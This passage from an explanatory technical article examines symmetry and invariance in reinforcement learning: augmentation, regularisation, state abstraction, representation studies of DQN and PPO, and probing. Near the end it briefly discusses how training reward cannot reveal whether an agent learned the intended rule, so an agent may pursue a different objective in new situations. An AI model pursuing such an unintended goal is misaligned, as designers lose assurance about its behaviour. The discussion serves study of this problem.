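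The alternative is to express everything relative to the robot's heading, which also gives symmetry about the vertical but requires a definition of "forward". Chen and colleagues trained both kinds of policy and then rotated the forward direction by 180 degrees. For a simulated humanoid, the score of a standard policy with heading-based coordinates fell from 13,142 to 58. The subequivariant policy scored 9,932 before the change and 10,106 after it. Its design largely guarantees this stability because it does not use a forward direction. However, it scored lower than the standard policy in ordinary conditions, and the test shows only that it avoids one way heading-based coordinates can fail.

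### Which distribution shifts built-in symmetry helps with

The 2023 theory assumes that an agent faces the same situations in deployment as in training. If the situations change, equivariance that was extrinsic in training can become correct or incorrect, so its effect on robustness depends on how they change.

Built-in symmetry makes an agent more robust to transformed versions of familiar situations when the task is still symmetric there. In the block-pushing experiment, it improved predictions in quadrants missing from training.

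When a change falls outside the symmetry group, such as a heavier pole, the built-in symmetry neither helps nor hurts directly, though it may help indirectly if the policy has learned the original task better. Chen and colleagues found that their subequivariant policy outscored a heading-based one on all six robot bodies withheld from training. Both policies had symmetry about the vertical, so this symmetry alone cannot explain the difference. The network designs also differed, and the scores varied widely between the three training runs.

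Built-in symmetry makes a policy less robust when situations that contradict the symmetry become more common. In the 70/30 example, the best equivariant policy gets the common state right and the rare one wrong. If the frequencies reverse after training, its error rises from 30 to 70 per cent, while an ordinary policy that learned both states still makes no errors.

Applying a symmetry to states the agent never saw in training can also make a policy worse. Suppose the agent trained only near the corner goal at (2,2), where it learned to go up from (1,1). If it now starts at (−1,1), an equivariant policy must go left, away from the goal. An ordinary policy has no guarantee there, but it might keep going up and right and reach the goal.

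If the asymmetry appears only after training, an ordinary policy may at first do no better than one with strict mirror symmetry. For example, when a robot's left motor weakens, neither policy has learned to compensate. With further training, the ordinary policy can learn separate responses for the two sides, but the symmetric policy cannot unless its observations include the fault.

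## Whether training on varied data produces a real invariance

A network without built-in symmetry has to learn any symmetry it needs from its training data. Designers encourage this in two ways. Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training examples, with the correct answers transformed to match. A picture of a shoe keeps the label "shoe" when it is upside down, but if a designer rotates a robot demonstration, the gripper's motion must rotate too. Invariance regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, whenever the outputs for an input and its transformed copy differ:

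total loss = task loss + ν · ½‖f(x) − f(gx)‖²

The number ν sets the weight of the penalty. Both methods allow the network to break the symmetry, so experiments are needed to check whether it still does after training, especially on inputs unlike its training data.

### Why a symmetric loss can produce an asymmetric function

Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, point out that augmentation minimises the loss averaged over the group:

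(1/|G|) Σ_g loss(f(gx), y)

This average is symmetric, but the function f that minimises it need not be. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives "shoe" a score of 10 when the shoe is upright and 30 when it is upside down, and gives every other class 0. Both scores give "shoe" a probability above 0.999, so the loss is almost zero and training does little to make the scores equal.

In a simple linear model, augmentation produces an exact symmetry. Suppose the model predicts ax₁ + bx₂ from two numbers, and the correct answer stays the same when the numbers are swapped. If the only training example is (3,1) with the answer 4, the weights a = 4/3 and b = 0 fit it but give 4/3 for (1,3). Augmentation adds (1,3) with the answer 4. Only a = b = 1 fits both examples, so the model computes x₁ + x₂, which is symmetric for every pair of numbers, including pairs not in the training data.

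Lyle and colleagues prove a general version for linear models if the transformations are linear, the inputs span the whole input space and the loss is strictly convex. Transforming the weights only reorders the terms in the average, so the loss stays the same. If the best weights were asymmetric, transforming them would give different weights with the same lowest loss. A strictly convex loss has at most one lowest point, so the best weights must be symmetric.

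The argument fails when many solutions fit equally well. Suppose the model can also learn a weight c in

x₁ + x₂ + c(x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂ − 4).

The last factor is zero for both (3,1) and (1,3), so every value of c fits the augmented data perfectly. But with c = 0.5, the model predicts 10 for (5,1) and 2 for (1,5). Swapping the inputs turns this solution into the one with c = −0.5, which fits the training data just as well. More examples would rule out this term, but a large neural network usually has many other ways to fit its training data.

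Averaging the predictions for c = 0.5 and c = −0.5 restores the symmetry, because both (5,1) and (1,5) then give 6. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves a similar result for neural networks. The average over all the networks that training could produce is equivariant if each set of initial weights is as likely as its transformed version and the architecture meets a condition that many designs satisfy. The theorem does not bound the error of an average over a few networks or guarantee that any single network is equivariant.

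Regularisation can also help choose between the solutions. In the example, a penalty on c² would select c = 0. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) shows that, under some conditions on the architecture, combining augmentation with regularisation makes the set of equivariant networks an attractor, so training moves nearby networks towards it.

### Digits and clothes

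Lyle and colleagues tested how far a learned invariance extends. They trained fully connected networks on images of either handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST), augmented with rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. They then rotated new images from each collection and measured how much the network's outputs varied.

The network's outputs varied little on new images of the kind it had trained on. But as the digit-trained network became more invariant on digits, its outputs varied more when the experimenters rotated images of clothes. Results on the unfamiliar images also differed more between training runs. In her thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) notes that digit-trained and clothing-trained networks differed in how well their invariance transferred. She suggests that clothing images are more varied, and that networks can extend an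 invariance to inputs between their training examples more easily than to inputs beyond them.

*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) compared augmentation and regularisation against weight sharing, which builds the invariance in. The researchers trained small perceptrons on digits rotated in quarter turns or shifted sideways in three steps, leaving out the 9 because a half turn makes it look like a 6. All the networks received augmented data. The table gives their accuracy, how much their raw class scores changed under the transformation, and how similar the most influential pixels were after the researchers realigned the images. A similarity of 1 means the same parts of the digit mattered in every orientation or position.

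| Transformation | Method | Accuracy | Change in scores | Pixel similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Shared weights | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | Augmentation alone | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Rotation | Augmentation and regularisation | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Shift | Shared weights | 96.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift | Augmentation alone | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Shift | Augmentation and regularisation | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |

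Augmentation alone gave nearly the same accuracy as shared weights, but it did not make the scores invariant, as the shoe example shows. The low pixel similarity suggests that the network learned separate features for each orientation. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same inefficiency in edge detection, where an augmented network has to learn edge filters at many orientations but a rotation-invariant network needs only one.

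Lyle found further evidence that networks learn rotated copies of an image separately, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. She compared gradients, the directions in which training on each image would change the weights. If a network has learned that four rotated copies show the same object, training on one copy should change the weights in much the same way as training on another. After training with rotated copies, the gradients for copies of one image were no more alike than those for different images. The copies' gradients did align when the network averaged its outputs over the four rotations, a design that guarantees this result.

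Regularisation brought the networks in Moskalev and colleagues' experiment close to the invariance of shared weights. The similarity of 0.95 is partly a product of the method, because they increased the penalty until the similarity reached at least that value. The loss of accuracy is more informative. The regularised networks scored 6.7 percentage points below networks with shared weights for rotations and 3.5 points below them for shifts.

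This drawback arises because the easiest way to give two inputs the same output is to respond less to both. A network that gives the same output for every input is perfectly invariant. In the linear example, training on the penalty alone would change the weights from (4/3, 0) to (2/3, 2/3). The predictions for (3,1) and (1,3) would then match, but both would be 8/3 instead of 4. Moskalev and colleagues found that their regularised networks became less sensitive to small changes of every kind with each of the three penalties they used.

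The invariance was tested on new data by gradually blending the digits with images of clothes. The invariance learned from augmentation deteriorated rapidly, even when the blend contained only a little clothing. Shared weights and regularisation kept the invariance error low throughout. But for rotations, the regularised network lost more accuracy than the one with shared weights, so a network can remain invariant on new data while its answers get worse.

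### Why another study found some transfer

*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about augmentation. It compared convolutional networks trained on digits rotated in steps of 45 degrees with networks that had built-in rotation symmetry and with untrained networks. For each network, it measured the distance between rotated copies of the same image in the features passed to the final classifier, relative to the distance between different images.

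The augmented networks' features were far more invariant on unfamiliar kinds of image than the untrained networks' features, and only somewhat less invariant than those of the networks with built-in symmetry. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that learned invariance carries over mildly to new data.

The class probabilities gave a different ranking, with the untrained networks the most invariant, followed by those with built-in symmetry and then the augmented ones. The untrained networks probably came first because they barely responded to the images. Kvinge and colleagues warn that the same insensitivity could make a trained network look invariant on images very different from its training data.

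These results conflict less with those of Moskalev and colleagues than the conclusions suggest. Both studies found class probabilities less invariant after augmentation than with built-in symmetry. Kvinge and colleagues' evidence of transfer comes from the features, and it looks strong partly because they compared them with those of an untrained network. The architecture may matter too, since they used convolutional networks while the other two studies used fully connected ones. The training images also differed in variety and in the rotations applied. With so many differences, we cannot tell from these studies which mattered most.

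### Extending a symmetry from some objects to others

In all these experiments, the networks trained on every kind of object in every orientation. A robot is more likely to see a few objects from all sides and many others from only one or two. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) asked whether a network can use the objects it has seen from all sides to learn how rotation affects the others.

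A perceptron, a convolutional network and a vision transformer were each trained on digits in eight orientations, with one digit's upright pose left out. For example, the training data might include every digit in all eight orientations except for upright 5s. A network that had learned what rotation does to digits in general should still recognise an upright 5. All three networks did considerably worse on the missing pose than on ordinary test images, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

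Accuracy on the missing pose improved when Perin and Deny used more orientations. With eight orientations, the nearest 5s in the training data are 45 degrees from upright. With 36, they would be 10 degrees away, and an upright 5 would look much like them. The network can then classify the upright 5 by its similarity to those images, without having learned anything from how the other digits rotate.

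Their theory makes this precise for infinitely wide networks, which behave like kernel methods. Such a method predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training input. An object in a pose missing from its training examples is easy to classify when it resembles the same object in neighbouring poses more than it resembles other objects. This requires closely spaced poses and objects that look different enough. Training on other objects in every pose does not by itself teach the network to recognise this object in the missing pose.

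Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that their architecture does not already contain. This is a broad claim, because their theory assumes that the measure of similarity stays fixed during training, while real networks change it as they learn. The theory did predict the behaviour of the small networks in their experiments. However, it covers ordinary supervised training, so it does not settle what large models learn from much more varied data.

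The evidence on larger models is mixed. Ollikka et al. (2025), whom Perin and Deny cite, found that humans still recognised objects in unusual poses better than state-of-the-art networks and most vision-language models did. The Lie derivative study described earlier found that larger networks and more training data reduced equivariance error. These results are compatible, because a model can become more equivariant with scale and still fail on rare poses.

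A designer who already knows the symmetry can supply the missing poses through augmentation, but a large group may contain too many transformations to use them all. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, prove that a small random sample can be enough for accuracy. Let r be the number of independent functions that a model combines, and r_inv the number of independent combinations of them that are invariant. The sample needs to contain on the order of

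r / r_inv

transformations to match the statistical benefit of using the whole group. If r is 1,000 and r_inv is 100, this ratio is 10, whether the group has a hundred members or a million.

Exact invariance is much harder to achieve. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently flexible model, omitting even one transformation can leave some asymmetry. Suppose a model's output varies with an object's orientation θ as cos θ. The variation cancels exactly when averaged over all four quarter turns, but a third of it remains if one turn is missing.

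These proofs concern a classical family of estimators for which augmenting the data is equivalent to averaging the fitted function. That equivalence does not hold for neural networks in general, but the proofs still show that a model can gain the full accuracy benefit of augmentation without becoming exactly invariant.

### When the agent gathers its own data

In reinforcement learning, the training data depend on what the agent does. A designer can augment each recorded transition by transforming both states and the action while keeping the reward:

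(s, a, r, s′) → (gs, ga, r, gs′)

A rotated copy of the agent's experience is correct only where the task is symmetric. On the five-by-five grid with the goal in one corner, the copy would record a reward for reaching the wrong corner, and the agent would learn from false experience.

Even correct copies cannot cover situations unrelated to any the agent has visited. Suppose the goal is at the centre and the agent always starts at (−2,−2), moving horizontally first. It visits five cells. Rotations and reflections raise the number of cells in its data to 21, but the four cells diagonally next to the goal, such as (1,1), are still missing because they form their own orbit and the agent has visited none of them.

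Augmentation can also give an imitation learner conflicting examples. If the demonstrations always go right from (−2,−2), their reflected copies go up from the same cell. A policy that outputs a single continuous direction and minimises squared error would average the two and move diagonally, with the same risk as in the earlier pillar example.

Small departures from symmetry may also matter more for a policy than for a classifier, because a policy's errors affect its later inputs and a classifier's do not. A slightly wrong action may lead to a state outside the policy's training data, where a learned symmetry is less reliable.

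### A jumping game

Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen (2018) showed in *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization* that augmentation can still greatly improve a policy. They used a simple video game in which a grey rectangle moves right along a floor and must jump at exactly one distance from a white obstacle to avoid crashing. They created 1,271 versions of the game by changing the height of the floor and the position of the obstacle, then trained on six and tested on the other 1,265.

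Without augmentation, the agent solved all six training versions but only 36 of the test versions, or 2.8 per cent. The experimenters then placed the 60-by-60-pixel game at a random position inside a larger black image and kept it there for the whole episode. With this change, the agent solved up to 1,263 test versions, or 99.8 per cent. Two learning algorithms showed the same pattern. The agent could also jump over two obstacles in a row, which it had never encountered in training.

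Most test versions placed the obstacle at a new distance from the agent's starting point. Shifting the whole picture does not change that distance. The shifts still helped because the right moment to jump depends only on the gap between agent and obstacle, and they showed the agent the same gap at many places on the screen. The background was black inside and outside the game, so a new obstacle position looked much like a shifted training scene once the agent came close. In a game with a detailed background or a visible border, the resemblance would be weaker.

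Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tried two methods that did not require them to specify the invariance. One rewarded updates that helped on several versions of the game at once, and the other was meant to remove information about the current version from the network's hidden layers. Neither outperformed ordinary training. The second did remove that information, but the agent still failed to generalise.

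### Learning to walk in every direction

In *Goal-Conditioned Batch Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Invariant Locomotion*, Mavalankar (2020) used recordings of simulated robots learning to walk straight ahead to train a policy that could walk towards a goal in any direction. For each recording, she turned the robot to a random heading and replayed the same actions in the simulator. The actions needed no conversion because the robot's body carries them out the same way whichever direction it faces. Replaying them also avoided creating inaccurate data, since the simulator computed what actually happened.

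One policy learned by imitating the original and rotated recordings. A second learned the same way, with an added penalty on differences between its internal encodings of matching situations, a form of invariance regularisation. The table shows the average of each robot's closest distance to its goal, so lower numbers are better.

| Training | Humanoid | Minitaur (four legs) | Ant (four legs) |
|---|---|---|---|
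| Original recordings | 2.78 | 1.40 | 2.16 |
| With rotated copies | 1.94 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| With rotated copies and penalty | 1.78 | 0.90 | 1.11 |

Rotated copies helped all three robots, and the penalty helped further. For the humanoid, the additional gain was small, at 0.16, compared with a standard deviation of almost 1 in its results. Unlike the regularised digit classifiers, these policies did not perform worse with the penalty. This may be because Mavalankar applied the penalty to an internal encoding while a separate part of the loss kept the actions accurate, but she did not test this.

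### Frames outside the training range

Mavalankar's results show that a policy can learn to handle many headings, but not that it can extend the symmetry to headings it never encountered. Her rotated copies covered the full circle, so the test goals required no new direction. A stricter experiment would leave a range of headings out of training and test the policy on them. If policies behave like Perin and Deny's classifiers, they should succeed when the omitted range is narrow and fail when it is wide.

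The door-opening experiment by Nakura and colleagues provides some evidence of this kind from robot cameras. Policies trained with varied cameras lost between 7 and 13 points when the test cameras moved outside the training range. They kept most of their ability, so they had learned more than a response to each individual view. But all three methods tested lost points, including the one that received every observed position in the robot's own frame.

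## Invariance of actions, of values and of internal representations

Nakura and colleagues' door-opening scores measure how well a policy acts from a new camera position. They don't reveal whether the network represents two views as the same scene or has learned a separate response to each. "The agent treats two states alike" can mean three things:

- It acts alike, choosing the same action in both states, or matching actions if the transformation also changes the action.
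- It values them alike, expecting the same future reward from both.
- Its activations, the numbers its hidden units produce, are alike.

If two states produce the same activations in the last hidden layer, they also produce the same outputs, because the network computes its outputs from those activations alone. However, different activations can also produce the same output. For example, if two hidden units have activations (3,1) in one state and (1,3) in another, and the output is their sum, the output is 4 in both states.

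An agent can also choose the same action in two states but value them differently, or value them equally but choose different actions. On the five-by-five grid with its goal at the centre and γ = 0.9, the best move from both (1,0) and (2,0) is left, but the cells are worth 1 and 0.9 respectively. The cells (2,0) and (0,2) are both worth 0.9, but the best move is left from the first and down from the second.

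### Which states an agent can merge

A state abstraction sorts states into groups and gives the agent only the current state's group. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the example of a wide hallway with its exit at the far end, where an agent can ignore its sideways position. Abstraction A is finer than abstraction B if B merges every pair of states that A merges.

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) orders five kinds of abstraction from finest to coarsest. The table lists what states must share to be grouped together under each kind. Each condition follows from the one above it, and the right-hand column gives two states that meet the condition in that row but not the one above.

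| What the states share | Why this does not imply the row above |
|---|---|
| For every action, the same reward and the same chances of reaching each group | – |
| The value of every action under every policy | One state pays 0.9 at once, the other pays 1 a step later |
| The value of every action under the optimal policy | One state leads to a room with one good button and one useless one, the other to a room with two good buttons |
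| A best action and its value | (1,1) and (2,0) on the grid |
| A best action | (1,0) and (2,0) on the grid |

The top row is called bisimulation. In an example from *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019), observations of a room are grouped by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, regardless of the wallpaper. The second row follows from the top row if "every policy" means every policy that acts the same way within each group. Otherwise, a policy could act differently in two equivalent states and earn different rewards.

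The button rooms have equal value under the optimal policy, which always presses a good button. If a good button gives a reward of 1, the states leading to the rooms both have value 0.9. Under a policy that presses at random, those states have values 0.45 and 0.9. In the next example, moving left is an optimal action from both (1,1) and (2,0), with value 0.9 from each, but moving down has value 0.9 from (1,1) and 0.729 from (2,0).

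Merging states that share only a best action can mislead an agent that learns values. Suppose two states have the same best action but are worth 0.2 and 1. If the agent merges them and visits them equally often, both appear to be worth 0.6. Given a choice between the 0.2 state and another worth 0.5, the agent would then choose the worse one. Walsh, Li and Littman report in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that planning with any of the four finer abstractions gives an optimal policy, but that planning and Q-learning can both fail with the coarsest. They note that methods that search directly for a policy may still work with it.

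One example is a grid world whose states have four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. Preserving the value of every action requires both coordinates and the colour. Preserving the best action and its value requires only the coordinates, and preserving the best action alone requires only the horizontal coordinate. But an agent that plans using only the horizontal coordinate finds a suboptimal policy.

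This hierarchy does not fully capture symmetry, because all five abstractions compare actions by name. Even the coarsest cannot merge the symmetric cells (2,0) and (0,2), whereas the MDP homomorphisms described earlier can.

### What two algorithms learned in the same maze

The choice of learning algorithm seems to affect which states a network represents similarly. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, compared two algorithms on a simulated labyrinth copied from an experiment with mice. Reaching the goal required six left-or-right choices. The networks received overhead images of the maze and a reward of 1 at the goal.

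DQN trains a network to estimate Q and picks the action with the highest estimate. PPO adjusts the action probabilities directly and learns state values only to make those adjustments less noisy. Both networks had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and differed only in their output layers. Both learned to solve the maze.

Halvagal and colleagues recorded each layer's activations in every state and subtracted the average. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the activations for pairs of states, which is 1 when the two lists of activations point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For each network, they compared the average similarity over all pairs with the averages over symmetric pairs and over pairs with the same best action.

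The DQN network had similar activations for symmetric states, but not for states that shared only a best action. The PPO network had similar activations for states with the same best action, but not for symmetric states. DQN also learned more accurate values. PPO used the same hidden layers for its policy and its value estimates, and Halvagal and colleagues conclude that training the policy had the most influence on what those layers learned.

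This difference is informative because the two groupings overlapped little. Of all state pairs, 2.4 per cent were symmetric, while 30 per cent shared a best action. Although 62 per cent of the symmetric pairs shared a best action, only 5 per cent of the pairs that shared a best action were symmetric. Symmetry therefore cannot explain why PPO represented same-action states similarly.

Halvagal and colleagues also use the overlap to explain a slight similarity between same-action states in the DQN network, but their figures don't support this well. Symmetric pairs make up 5 per cent of same-action pairs and 2.4 per cent of all pairs. If only symmetry affected similarity, the average similarity of same-action pairs would exceed that of all pairs by just 2.6 per cent of the gap between symmetric and other pairs.

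The overlap should have had a larger effect on PPO. Among symmetric pairs, 62 per cent share a best action, compared with 30 per cent of all pairs. If similarity depended only on sharing a best action, the similarity of symmetric pairs would exceed the average by 32 per cent of the gap between same-action pairs and other pairs. But it stayed near the average. Something else must have made the PPO network's representations of symmetric states less similar, perhaps the states' distance from each other in the maze.

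### Was the learning objective responsible?

Another difference is that DQN learns from a store of old experience, while PPO learns only from what its current policy does. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third algorithm, SARSA, which learns values as DQN does but uses current experience as PPO does. They used a smaller labyrinth with four choices and retrained DQN and PPO on it. SARSA's activations resembled DQN's, with high similarity between symmetric states, which suggests that the objective matters more than the source of the data.

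The control has a weakness that the study does not discuss. SARSA received extra rewards based on its distance from the goal, to help it learn. Symmetric states are equally far from the goal, so these rewards may have made the network more likely to represent those states alike.

The pattern was weaker outside the maze. In CartPole, the researchers compared 500 random states with their mirror images. Only DQN represented a state and its mirror image as more alike than a random pair, but both networks represented states similarly when they chose the same action in them. In Pong, DQN represented mirrored states as only slightly more alike than random pairs, and PPO grouped states by action mainly in its last layers.

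They also described a smaller labyrinth in words to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large language model, and asked it to find the goal. In all six formats used to describe the labyrinth, the model's activations were similar for positions with the same best action. Activations for symmetric positions were clearly more alike than those for other positions at the same depth only when the prompt drew the labyrinth as a tree. The effect was weaker when the prompt listed the connections in the tree's order, and absent when it listed them in random order.

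### Symmetry or value?

DQN may have represented symmetric states alike only because they had equal values. Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that grouping this maze's states by symmetry or by value gives the same groups, and they attribute the result to DQN's need to represent values. Their conclusion that DQN learns the task's symmetry is therefore stronger than the maze experiment supports.

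The size of the values makes this explanation plausible. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cell 10 steps from the goal is worth 0.91 and one 60 steps away is worth 0.55. But in either cell, the values of the best move and a step in the wrong direction differ by less than 0.02. Most of the variation DQN has to predict therefore comes from distance to the goal rather than the choice of move.

DQN's last hidden layer also can't have been exactly invariant. Identical activations would have produced the same best action in both states of a symmetric pair, but in 38 per cent of pairs the two states did not share a best action.

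A test on the five-by-five grid could distinguish the two explanations. The cells (2,0), (0,2) and (−1,1) are all worth 0.9, and neither (0,2) nor (−1,1) shares a best action with (2,0), but only (0,2) is symmetric with it. If a trained network represented (2,0) as more like (0,2) than like (−1,1), equal values and shared actions could not explain the difference. Repeating the comparison for many such cells would make it less likely that some other visual resemblance was responsible.

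PPO's result is also ambiguous, because cosine similarity detects invariance but not equivariance. Suppose a CartPole network reverses the sign of every activation when the state is reflected. Its representation is exactly equivariant, but the cosine similarity between mirrored states is −1. PPO could have learned an equivariant representation that this measure missed.

Halvagal and colleagues say that they did not test this and suggest looking for a matrix W such that

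z(gs) ≈ Wz(s),

where z(s) is the list of activations in state s. The last hidden layer has 128 units, so W would have 16,384 entries and could fit a small set of states by chance. A convincing test would have to check W on pairs of states that the researchers had not used to fit it.

### Transfer between Atari games

If DQN learns more of a task's structure, it might also learn a related game faster. Halvagal and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and QRDQN on one Atari game for 10 million steps, then replaced the output layer and trained each network on another game for 20 million steps. QRDQN is a variant of DQN that estimates the distribution of future rewards. Each table cell gives the average final reward without the earlier training, followed by the average with it.

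| Earlier game, then new game | DQN | QRDQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, then Breakout | 4.15, 4.90 | 4.34, 4.87 | 5.13, 4.73 |
| Space Invaders, then Breakout | 4.15, 5.45 | 4.34, 4.73 | 5.13, 5.06 |
| Breakout, then Pong | 11.78, 12.69 | 13.18, 13.33 | 2.12, −1.67 |
| Space Invaders, then Pong | 11.78, 5.89 | 13.18, 11.79 | 2.12, −2.05 |
| Breakout, then Space Invaders | 19.27, 19.29 | 21.65, 22.49 | 15.72, 15.17 |
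| Pong, then Space Invaders | 19.27, 20.17 | 21.65, 20.15 | 15.72, 16.82 |

(The study prints a reward of 4.15 for QRDQN after moving from Breakout to Space Invaders, which contradicts the gain of 0.84 beside it. The 22.49 here comes from the gain.)

Earlier training raised the average in five of six cases for DQN, four for QRDQN and one for PPO. Most of the gains were small. Of the nine gains for DQN and QRDQN, only DQN's gain when moving from Space Invaders to Breakout exceeded the standard deviations of both results. The largest change in the table was DQN's drop when moving from Space Invaders to Pong.

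Halvagal and colleagues attribute that loss to the direction of the symmetry, which is vertical in Space Invaders and horizontal in Pong. But the symmetry is also vertical in Breakout, and DQN and QRDQN both improved slightly when they moved from Breakout to Pong, so the explanation does not fit that transfer.

They concede that the results show only a correlation between representing symmetry and transferring well, and that more than three random seeds would be preferable. They suggest testing for causation by training PPO with an added objective that makes it represent symmetric states alike. The evidence for the correlation is also limited, because they measured activations in only one of these three games, Pong, where DQN's preference for mirrored states was slight. When the earlier training lasted 200 million steps, transfer was mostly neutral or negative, though that experiment used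 a single seed.

In another comparison, DQN performed more steadily than PPO on rotated Atari images. The agents had trained on the rotated images, so the comparison measures how well they learn in a new orientation, not whether a trained policy still works when the reference frame changes.

### Does a navigation agent's representation form a map?

A network can represent locations without preserving their spatial layout. *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space* (Muryy, Siddharth and colleagues, 2019) examined an agent that Zhu and colleagues had trained in 2017 to navigate simulated rooms. The agent received its current view and an image of its goal view, and moved in half-metre steps and quarter turns. One of its hidden layers produced a vector of 512 numbers for each combination of location, viewing direction and goal.

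If this list worked like a map, nearby places would have similar numbers. The correlation between distance in the room and distance between the lists was only 0.09 in a simulated bathroom and 0.14 to 0.24 in three other rooms. Zhu and colleagues had reported 0.62. Muryy and colleagues got a similar figure, 0.67, only when they compared pairs with the same goal and viewing direction.

The lists clustered mainly by goal and then by viewing direction, and location changed gradually within each cluster. This arrangement makes sense for choosing actions, because an agent that has to turn left when facing north may have to go straight ahead when facing west from the same spot. It resembles PPO's grouping by action. Like PPO, this agent learned a policy and values together, but Muryy and colleagues did not compare it with an agent that learned only values.

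They then trained a decoder, a small separate network, to recover the agent's location from the 512 numbers. To test whether the representation was geometrically consistent, they averaged the lists for two locations and checked whether the decoder placed the average halfway between them. The errors did not grow steadily with the distance between the two locations, although they would in a simple geometric representation. A similar test with viewing directions showed no systematic bias, but the errors varied widely.

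For comparison, they built a representation by hand from the angles between visible points. Its correlation with physical distance was 0.99, and its midpoint errors grew steadily with distance. They warn against comparing error sizes, because this representation was built from idealised points visible in every direction, while the agent received realistic pictures. The midpoint test also depends on the decoder, which learned from real lists and may handle an average of two lists badly even if the agent's representation is sound.

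### Information that the policy does not use

Such a decoder is also called a probe. A probe can find frame information in a network even when the policy does not depend on the frame. Suppose a hidden layer holds three numbers, (dx, dy, x), where dx and dy give the target's position relative to the agent and x is the agent's own position in the room. The output layer gives x a weight of zero. If the whole scene moves 5 units to the right, the activations change from, say, (−1, 0, 2) to (−1, 0, 7), but the action stays the same. A probe can recover x perfectly, although the policy is exactly invariant to the shift.

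Training creates little pressure to remove x from such a layer. The early layers may pass x on from the input, and the loss does not penalise information that leaves the output unchanged. A value estimate that shares the layer may also depend on x, even if the policy doesn't.

A probe can also recover a different quantity from the one it appears to find. The body-frame swimmers that Jiao and colleagues trained had no compass. But if a swimmer faces at an angle θ anticlockwise from upstream in open water, it measures the flow as

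(−cos θ, sin θ).

Because the current always ran the same way in training, a probe could learn to recover the compass heading from these two numbers. If the experimenters then turned the wake by 90 degrees, the probe's answer would be wrong by 90 degrees, while the swimmer's actions would rotate correctly with the wake. The activations held the heading relative to the current, and the probe had learned to convert it to a compass heading using the current's direction in training.

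A flexible probe may also do much of the computation. Muryy and colleagues used decoders with two or three layers, which could compute a location from features that describe only the view. The agent's first stage was ResNet-50, an image network trained before the agent learned to navigate, so some of the decodable information may have come from that network. Running the same decoder on an agent with untrained navigation layers would show how much decodable information the navigation training added.

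Simple probes have the opposite problem. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, so it is less able to compute the answer itself. But if a network represents the heading θ as cos θ and sin θ, no weighted sum of the two equals θ all the way round the circle. A probe trained to output θ could then fail even though the policy relies on the heading at every step.

To find out whether the policy uses the information a probe has found, an experimenter has to change that part of the activations and see whether the action changes. In the three-number example, changing x from 2 to 7 while leaving dx and dy alone would not change the action, however accurately a probe could decode x.

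## Why success in training does not show which invariance was learned

Changing individual activations requires access to the network and some idea of where to look. Designers always know how much reward the agent earned in training, but a nearly perfect score does not show that the agent learned the intended rule or its invariances.

Suppose an agent starts each episode at the centre of a cross-shaped maze. It receives a compass reading and a colour picture of its surroundings, chooses one of the four arms and walks to the end, where the episode finishes. In training it always starts facing east. The goal is always at the end of the north arm, which is on the agent's left, and the wall there is red, while the other end walls are grey. The agent soon reaches the goal every time. At least three rules would produce this behaviour:

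| Rule | Frame | Does turning the agent change the chosen arm? | Does moving the red wall change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go north" | Axes fixed to the surroundings | No | No |
| "Turn left" | The agent's body at the start | Yes | No |
| "Go to the red wall" | Centred on the wall | No | Yes |

The argument that reward cannot identify the rule has two premises. One is that training constrains a policy only on the states the agent visits. Exploration widens that set, since an agent that tries the south arm learns that it is empty. But no choice of arm can make the agent start facing west or move the red wall. (In a maze where the agent could turn round at the junction, exploration would provide some evidence against "turn left".)

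The other premise is that rules with different invariances can give the same action in every visited state. If they do, they also earn the same reward. Full reward is then equally probable under "go north" and "go to the red wall", so

odds after training = odds before training × 1.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states a more general version as a lemma. If the training environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other objective in new situations. The argument supports only "may", because the agent could have learned exactly what the designer wanted, although its reward is no evidence that it did.

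### Whether a preference for simple rules settles the matter

An agent may be predisposed to learn some invariances rather than others. Countless functions fit any set of training data, yet networks often generalise well, so something must favour some functions over others. If networks favour simple rules, a designer may be able to work out which rule is simplest and expect the agent to learn it.

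However, even with the same maze and goal, the simplest rule depends on how the designer encodes the inputs and actions. If the actions are "north", "east", "south" and "west", a network can follow "go north" by giving the same output every time. If they are "forward", "left", "back" and "right", it can follow "go left" that way, but to go north it must calculate the action from the compass reading. Similarly, "go to the red wall" may be easy to learn from a colour picture but impossible from a black-and-white one in which the red and grey walls look equally bright.

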